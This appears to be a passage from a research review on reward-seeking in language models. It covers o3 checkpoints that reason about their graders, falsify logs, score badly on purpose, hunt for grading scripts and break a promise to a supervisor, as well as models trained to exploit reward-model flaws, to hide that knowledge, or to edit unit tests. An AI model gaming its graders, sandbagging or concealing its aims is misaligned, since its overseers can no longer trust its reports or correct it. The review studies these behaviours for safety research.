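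More talk of reward did not consistently change the model's behaviour. In one scenario, the model answers a private survey about the powers it would like to have, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. During training, the model considered more and more possibilities for what the scenario rewarded, while its rate of misbehaviour rose and fell but ended close to where it began. Perhaps the reasoning had little influence on the choice, or the model's many guesses about the reward favoured different choices.

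The researchers also ran some of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used to find broader misalignment in models that learned to cheat, and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in o3's training environments throughout this period, so the model reasoned more about graders without having been rewarded for many successful exploits. Such reasoning may have helped it in legitimate ways, for instance by leading it to check unstated requirements.

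The model's reasoning became harder to read as training went on. The model started using words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or scoring it, which the researchers noticed only after reading many samples. It also used "Redwood", apparently from Redwood Research, for almost anything connected with evaluation or deception. METR had seen GPT-5 make a similar attribution. A keyword search for "reward" or "grader" would miss much of this.

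### After later training and in real use

OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, including for alignment. The effect of this further training on metagaming varied a great deal. The table compares o3 at the end of capabilities training with the released model in two of the scenarios.

| | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, after | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
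| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In another scenario, which tests whether the model falsely claims to have finished an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI points out that a model could get through alignment training by adjusting its guess about what the training rewards, without adopting the values it was meant to teach.

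The log scenario looks like a success, but the model may have learned to behave well there while leaving its reasoning about graders unwritten. The researchers could not yet tell which. Anthropic found that grader awareness often shows up in activations but not in text, which makes the second possibility more credible, although the finding comes from a different company's models. The finding also means that a low rate of written metagaming isn't good evidence that a policy ignores its grader.

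Metagaming was rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool and in about 0.03% of sampled model turns in ChatGPT. These figures come from different models and aren't comparable, and they cover only reasoning that the models wrote down. Like the low grader awareness in Anthropic's internal records, they suggest that much of this reasoning depends on features of tests and training environments.

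### What a sentence about reward can mean

Suppose a user asks for a 200-word summary, and the model reasons that a grader will probably check the length. It then writes 200 words. There are at least three explanations for the sentence about the grader:

- **Aim.** The model wants a high score and writes 200 words to get it.
- **Means.** The model wants something else that a high score would serve, such as avoiding modification. Or it wants to help the user and takes the likely check as a clue to what the user needs.
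- **Prediction.** The model has made a guess about its situation, which has no effect on the summary. It would have written 200 words anyway.

Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking clearly excludes only a prediction that has no effect on behaviour. A model that treats the grader as a guide to what the user wants is a mixed case, because its behaviour would change with its beliefs about the grader only until the grader and the user clearly disagreed.

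Examples from early in Opus 4.8's training show why it matters whether the grader's criteria conflict with the user's request. In one, a user wanted a promotional post without hashtags in the body. The model listed what "the grader probably checks", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Every item on the list followed from the user's request. The model would have done the same thing if it had cared only about the user, so the passage can't show what it was aiming at.

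In another example, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set earlier and considered how it might still satisfy the grader. An assistant focused on the user would probably have asked about the date instead. Anthropic concluded that the model at this stage saw itself as "prioritizing the appearance of task success over actual task success". The researchers found no clear instances of such explicit reasoning in the final model, which also behaved better overall than earlier ones.

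Some of o3's reasoning is more explicit. In the survey scenario, it wrote that it had to decide what to tell the board "to maximize final reward". But in the same passage it said that it wanted to pass, and explained in brackets that this meant completing tasks. It also used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. The passage may express a desire for reward, or it may use the vocabulary of training to talk about doing the task well. The wording alone doesn't show which, as Turner argued about such statements in general.

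A model may also reason about its grader out of habit. Reinforcement learning makes everything the model wrote in a high-scoring episode more likely, including sentences that contributed nothing to the score. If a model speculates about its grader in episodes that score well, it may do so more often in later ones, even if the speculation never affects its answers. The growth of metagaming over training could therefore reflect a reinforced habit of writing about graders. The searches for a hidden grader are harder to explain as habit because the model acted on its guess, although looking for test files can become a habit too.

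Most of the overoptimized chat policies in earlier sections answered directly, so there is no such reasoning to read. The graders in o3's capabilities training may also have been quite unlike a learned reward model. A model's statements about its reward are most useful for suggesting beliefs that researchers could then change, as Højmark and colleagues did with models from the same stretch of o3's training.

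## Experiments that change what a model believes is rewarded

Only a policy that pursues reward as its goal should change its answers as soon as it believes that different answers score well. The most direct test for this goal is therefore to change what the model believes about its grader.

Researchers use *synthetic document finetuning* to change what a model believes is rewarded. They train the model to predict invented news articles, memos and papers written as though some claim were true, and the model comes to treat the claim as background knowledge. Marks and colleagues used this method to give a model beliefs about RLHF reward models, then trained it to act on those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues used it to measure how far models act on beliefs about a grader without being deliberately trained to do so.

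### Teaching a model about reward-model flaws

Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden aim so that four teams could practise finding it. They finetuned it on documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or to answers that end by recommending a film. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws. The model also exploited the other five, and new flaws that the researchers described to it at test time.

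Training had never rewarded the model for exploiting those five flaws, so it had to draw on what it had read about reward models. Separate habits, one for recipes and another for films, would not have covered the five flaws.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, counted how many of the applicable flaws each one exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They trained on 46 flaws and excluded every example to which a held-out flaw applied. They then wrote 100 test prompts for each of ten flaws, five from training and five held out.

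DPO raised the rate of exploitation for both groups of flaws. Before DPO, the model had already been trained on documents describing all the flaws, so the documents alone can't explain the increase on the held-out ones. Training on the other flaws must have made the model more likely to exploit flaws it had seen only in the documents. When the researchers instead finetuned the model to imitate high-scoring answers, exploitation generalized less well to the held-out flaws.

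They also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active where the model exploited a flaw, for instance when it gave a country's population in brackets or urged the user to vote. The feature was also active on the documents' descriptions of the flaws. This suggests that many exploits share a mechanism. However, the feature is also active on chemistry terms, and its activity doesn't show that it causes the exploits.

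A simpler possible explanation is that the documents gave the model the impression that AI assistants in general put chocolate in recipes. Training on some of these quirks may then have strengthened its tendency to act like the assistants in the documents. In one conversation, the replicated model described its way of expressing probabilities as "a common trait among many AI language models". To test this explanation, researchers could write documents in which assistants add chocolate even though reward models give it low scores.

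Even if the model did aim at reward, the experiment shows only that developers can instil that aim. Sheshadri and colleagues scored answers by how many flaws they exploited, and their model had read descriptions of those flaws. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model's flaws raise some scores by accident, and the policy doesn't get a list of them.

The replication also shows why asking a model can't settle the matter. After DPO, the model often revealed its knowledge of the flaws to an automated interrogator. The researchers then trained it to conceal this knowledge, and the rate of disclosure fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator already knew what it was hiding, but the model kept exploiting the flaws. Marks and colleagues' model concealed its knowledge somewhat less well. When they had it continue a third-person text about "the assistant", it revealed information about the flaws in 11.4%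 of samples.

### Setting the grader against another authority

Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure an aim that reinforcement learning might have produced as a side effect. They began with harmless choices of coding style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with either a loop or a one-line expression called a comprehension. If documents say the grader prefers comprehensions, and the model starts to write more of them, it may be trying to please the grader.

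But the model may also have concluded that users like comprehensions. The researchers call this *belief transfer*, and it spoiled their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with European law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities responded about equally, whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell them apart. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that documents about comprehensions might simply prime the model to write them.

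Their solution was to instil two conflicting preferences at once. One copy of a model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy reads the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often they write comprehensions:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Here f is a behaviour such as writing comprehensions, ¬f is the alternative, G is the grader and D is the opposing authority. R is the rate of f in the copy that holds the beliefs in brackets.

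Suppose the copy whose grader prefers comprehensions writes them 85% of the time, and the copy whose grader prefers loops writes them 25% of the time. The gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model followed users' preferences instead, the rates would be reversed and the gap would be −60. A model that ignored both the grader and users would write comprehensions equally often in both copies, however strong its own tendency to write them, and the gap would be zero. The text given to both copies mentions comprehensions equally often, so any effect of those mentions on how often the model writes them also cancels out.

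For most comparisons, the researchers replace each rate R with its log odds, ln(R / (1 − R)). In the example, the gap becomes 1.73 + 1.10 = 2.83. This prevents a very common or very rare behaviour from looking insensitive to belief just because its rate can't change much.

They used three pairs of styles: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops as soon as one occurs. The authorities were an automated OpenAI code grader, the worldwide community of people who program with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law. They included the law as a control because a model has no natural reason to be loyal to it.

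The researchers used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each preference. They checked that the documents described only what each authority wanted and never showed an AI system complying. If a model changed its style, it therefore could not have been copying AI systems in the documents, which remains a possible explanation for the results of the experiments on reward-model flaws.

### Checking the method on models with a known aim

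Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to test whether the gap measures what it should. For each one, they instructed the model to do what either the grader, users or the leadership wanted in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then rewrote the model's reasoning in those runs to present pleasing that authority as its own goal, and finetuned a copy of the model on the rewritten runs.

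On short programming tasks, every organism sided with the authority it had learned to please. The organism trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions. The original gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader on these tasks and on three other evaluations. Training it to please users moved it towards users on all four, but on the other three it still leaned slightly towards the grader.

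The method seems better at detecting a change than at measuring an absolute level. A positive gap in a single model could partly reflect how the documents describe each authority, but it is harder to explain a larger gap that way when it appears in a later version of the same model, finetuned on the same documents.

The model organisms were also easy cases, because their reasoning had been rewritten to focus on what one authority wanted, and a modest amount of imitation training probably gave them a fairly shallow preference. Success with them doesn't guarantee that the method would find an aim that a model never states.

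### The trend over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its capabilities. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions of conflict. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations, including the four they had used for the organisms. The other ten set a small programming task within a moral or safety dilemma, such as whether to disable a compliance monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

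The average gap in the grader's favour over each of the other authorities, across all 14 evaluations, increased between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps among the other authorities changed much less. The growing sensitivity was therefore mostly specific to the grader, which a general readiness to follow any documented preference would not explain.

The results behind this average varied considerably between evaluations. On short programming tasks, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was above 0.99 for every comparison with the grader. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, it was only 0.17 for the comparison between the grader and users, so that gap more likely shrank. Of the 30 comparisons on the ten added evaluations, 20 had a probability above 0.95.

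For the overall average, the probability rounds to 1, but it accounts only for random variation in the sampled answers. The researchers finetuned each copy once, and another run on different documents might have given somewhat different results. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, the final rates fell within 4 points of one another. The repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, though, so the true variation is probably larger.

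One evaluation tests honesty. A model can finish a programming task only by using a file-editing tool, but to get the permission it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers gave one copy of the model documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants tasks finished.

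| | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 | 2 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 | 68 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after documents led it to believe that its grader rewards finishing the task. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior almost completely. One would expect this from a model that already assumed its grader rewarded finishing. If the model simply had a habit of finishing tasks, neither set of documents would have changed its behavior.

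At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so many documents about honesty made honesty more salient to the model. Both copies were trained on such documents, so salience can't explain why their rates differed so much at the late checkpoint. However, the documents described situations much like the test, so the model did not have to generalize its new belief very far. The difference between checkpoints appeared again in a scenario where a model must falsify a report to succeed.

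### What reward-hacking training changes

Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained to cheat on programming tasks, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to edit the unit tests that graded their work. Højmark and colleagues compared each with the model it came from, using the same documents as before. The table gives the gap in the use of comprehensions on short programming tasks, in percentage points.

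| | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, average over the three other authorities | 33 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120b, grader against users | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5, average over the three other authorities | 2 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5, grader against users | 0 | 7 |

Unit tests check what a program does, and their results don't normally depend on whether it builds a list with a comprehension or a loop. Learning to edit the tests would not in itself make a model prefer one over the other, so habits specific to that training don't explain the larger gap well. The models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. This also goes beyond most earlier evidence about exploits, which showed that models found flaws but not that they did so because of a belief about the grader.

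The smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less deeply and reasoned less about reward. But the documents were about OpenAI, which didn't develop Kimi, so they may have affected it less. On the promise-breaking evaluation, some of Kimi's gaps were smaller after the training or even favoured other authorities, though these estimates were very uncertain because the model almost never wrote error-catching code there.

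Finetuning on the documents may have changed more than one belief. Afterward, the gpt-oss-120b cheater still passed an impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model, by writing code that gave a special answer for that test. It edited the test file, the kind of cheating it had learned from Redwood's training, in only 2% of runs, no more than the original did. Højmark and colleagues did not test models on a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after document finetuning, which would have shown how large such side effects are.

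### Whether the models chose the grader or only remembered it

When asked directly, all the o3 checkpoints could reliably name the grader's preference and usually the other authority's too. They mentioned these preferences much less often while writing code, and when they did, it was almost always the grader's. Later checkpoints mentioned them more often. In the longest fifth of reasoning traces on the ten added evaluations, the share that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1% to 11%.

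This weakens the contrast the method depends on. If a model recalls only that the grader likes single quotation marks, it may use them to please the grader or because it assumes everyone likes them, which is belief transfer again. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference for single quotation marks, did not mention the leadership's preference for double ones, and used single ones throughout.

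To control for recall, Højmark and colleagues kept only samples whose reasoning stated at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap in favour of the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each authority. But a sample could pass this filter by stating only the grader's preference, and at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples passed on each of the ten added evaluations. The control shows that misremembering doesn't account for the trend, but not that the models weighed two preferences and chose the grader's.

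The researchers argue that uneven recall reflects what a model cares about. In the clearest case, they asked the organism devoted to OpenAI's leadership what European law preferred, and it answered correctly only 27% of the time. When they trained it on the documents about European law alone, it was right every time, so the documents about the leadership had been crowding out a belief the model could learn. In a closer study of 312 answers to the same question, the organism recalled both preferences in 18% but still gave the leadership's.

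If uneven recall works this way in o3, thinking mainly of the grader is part of seeking reward. But a model could instead have a reinforced habit of thinking about graders, and follow the grader's preference because it is the only one that comes to mind. If there were enough samples that mention both authorities, comparing the two directions of conflict in them would distinguish these explanations.

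A few such samples exist. In one promise-breaking run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats lying as a failure, worked out that the grader would only run unit tests, and described its plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out. Here the model did consider both preferences. But the researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

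### Why the researchers did not just tell the model

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work. The main difficulty is that models can recognize the statement as part of a test. In a simple example from Højmark and colleagues, the user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint answered 4. In other cases, a model treated the stated preference as a trap and sided with the user or the leadership, perhaps because it expected the real evaluators to approve.

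The study also counted signs of reward-seeking in transcripts from evaluations designed to bring it out. According to a language model that labeled the transcripts, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of them and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In tasks that provided a command line, both checkpoints searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of runs, and the late checkpoint did so more often. Højmark and colleagues included runs where the model came across such a file while exploring for other reasons, so being counted doesn't by itself show an intention to cheat.

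Apart from these searches, the signs of reward seeking did not consistently increase with training. When the researchers stated opposing preferences in the prompt, both checkpoints leaned towards the grader. The early checkpoint leaned further when the statement was in the system or developer instructions. When it was in the user's message, the gap between the grader and the leadership was 50 points for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one, while the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69. Five other prompt-based evaluations also gave mixed results on which checkpoint sought reward more.

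The late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gap whatever it was aiming for. It also did more metagaming, which made its choices harder to interpret. In gpt-5.5, a newer, safety-trained model, a short prefix designed to trigger metagaming turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it. The gap is therefore a poor measure of a stable aim.

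These are good reasons to distrust the prompts, but the disagreement between the methods also affects how convincing the main result is. The researchers reject prompting partly because it doesn't show the rise over training that they expected, and favour document finetuning partly because it does. They also revised the documents and the training recipe extensively before getting reliable results. The rise in o3 would be more convincing if they had fully settled the method in advance. The results from Redwood's models help because another organization had trained them and it was clear beforehand which versions should have the larger gaps.

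### Objections to reading the gap as a goal

The o3 checkpoints had not been through safety training, so they can't show how the released model would have behaved. This limitation matters less for the question of whether reinforcement learning can create sensitivity to the grader. Later training might have reduced that sensitivity, or taught the model that graders reward honesty. These two outcomes would look the same until the model's beliefs about its grader changed. Finished models can also have this sensitivity, since gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points before Redwood trained it to cheat.

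Some of the instilled preferences are hard to believe, because a grader might well reward a coding style but it is odd for a company's leadership to insist on quotation marks. If the model believes the documents about the grader more readily than the others, the gap will exaggerate the grader's influence. This would explain why the gap grows during training only if the difference in credibility grew too. Højmark and colleagues asked two checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were on a 20-point scale. The later checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, and the drops were similar for all the authorities. They also searched about 80,000 answers for suspicion that the preferences had been planted, and found one case. Neither check is decisive, since a model may doubt something without writing it down. But the gap also grows in the honesty experiment, where both sets of preferences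 are reasonably plausible.

The gap also can't show whether a model values a high score as an end or as a means to something else, since both would produce the same rates. A large gap is enough to meet the definition of an operative objective but not Turner's conditions, which include the model trying to influence the reward signal itself.

A small gap is also hard to interpret, because researchers studying an unfamiliar model would not know whether it was indifferent to the grader or whether the documents had failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences. The trend so far comes from one training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks.

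### From coded graders to learned reward models

For overoptimization in RLHF, the largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't involve learned reward models. Redwood used unit tests to grade the models it trained to cheat, and the documents about o3's grader describe automated checks on code. No experiment has isolated how training against a learned reward model under a KL limit changes a policy's sensitivity to beliefs about its reward.

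Reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend more on its beliefs about a grader, even when no one intends this. It is therefore too strong to claim that reward only strengthens particular behaviours in language models in general. Marks and colleagues' experiment and its replication show that a chat model can also hold beliefs about learned reward models and act on them to exploit flaws it was never trained to exploit. The evidence still lacks a case in which an ordinary preference-trained reward model, by itself, makes a model's choices depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

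The effect may be weaker in RLHF, because a learned reward model's quirks are harder to guess than the rules of a test suite, and general habits can earn much of the reward. But Højmark and colleagues point out that conversation may be where a model trained on human feedback is most aware of what its grader rewards, and nobody has yet used their method there. Their results on code could therefore understate or overstate what the method would find in chat.

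The KL limit also can't show whether a policy is following a habit or its beliefs about the reward model. Suppose a reference model answers with a list half the time, and training against a reward model that scores lists higher raises this to 90%. As in the earlier example of short and long answers, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Researchers then finetune one copy of the trained policy on documents saying that the reward model scores lists higher and users prefer prose, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the policy had a habit of writing lists, both copies would do so 90% of the time, and the gap between them would be zero. If it followed its beliefs about the reward model, it might write lists 90% of the time in one copy and 10% in the other, a gap of 80 points. Both kinds of policy gave the same answers in training, so they had the same KL divergence, which depends only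 on what a policy does under the beliefs it had then.

An experiment to close the gap would start from a single reference model and train it against a learned reward model under several KL budgets. Researchers would save checkpoints from before and after the gold reward peaks, then instil in them opposing beliefs about what the reward model and users prefer. These beliefs should concern features of ordinary chat responses. Some features should be neutral, such as the choice between a list and a paragraph where the reward model has no preference, to test whether the policy responds to new beliefs at all. Others should be features that training rewarded, such as length or confidence, to test whether a new belief can override an old habit.

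The same experiment should be run on the reference model, since it may already follow hints about what a grader wants, and on a copy of it finetuned to imitate best-of-n answers chosen by the reward model. That copy would learn what high-scoring answers look like without being trained on its own scores. If its gap grew as much as that of a reinforcement learning policy with the same proxy reward, the effect would not be specific to reinforcement learning.

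On the bounded correction reading, the gap should be no larger after RLHF than in the reference model, even past the peak of the gold reward. The reinforced habits reading also predicts no growth, and that the policy would keep giving long or confident answers even when it believed the reward model scored them poorly. If the policy had come to pursue reward as a goal, the gap should grow with training, and new beliefs about what is rewarded should change both neutral and rewarded features. If the gap began to grow near the peak, that would link the change to overoptimization more closely than the shape of the gold curve can.

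Researchers could train models on the same programming tasks, scoring some runs with unit tests and others with a reward model trained on human comparisons of the code. This would show whether the results depend on the kind of grader or only on the subject. Using the same KL limits in both sets of runs would keep the effect of drift from being mistaken for an effect of the grader.

The model released by Sheshadri and colleagues could serve as a check on the method, since it was trained to exploit what it believed about reward models. If opposing documents did not produce a clear gap in that model, a small gap in an ordinary RLHF policy would mean little. The policies would also have to be capable enough to hold beliefs about their graders, and the 1.2-billion-parameter model in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments is probably too small. Eight checkpoints would require 288 finetuned copies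 at 36 per checkpoint, the number used in the o3 study, so a first attempt would probably need fewer features and authorities.
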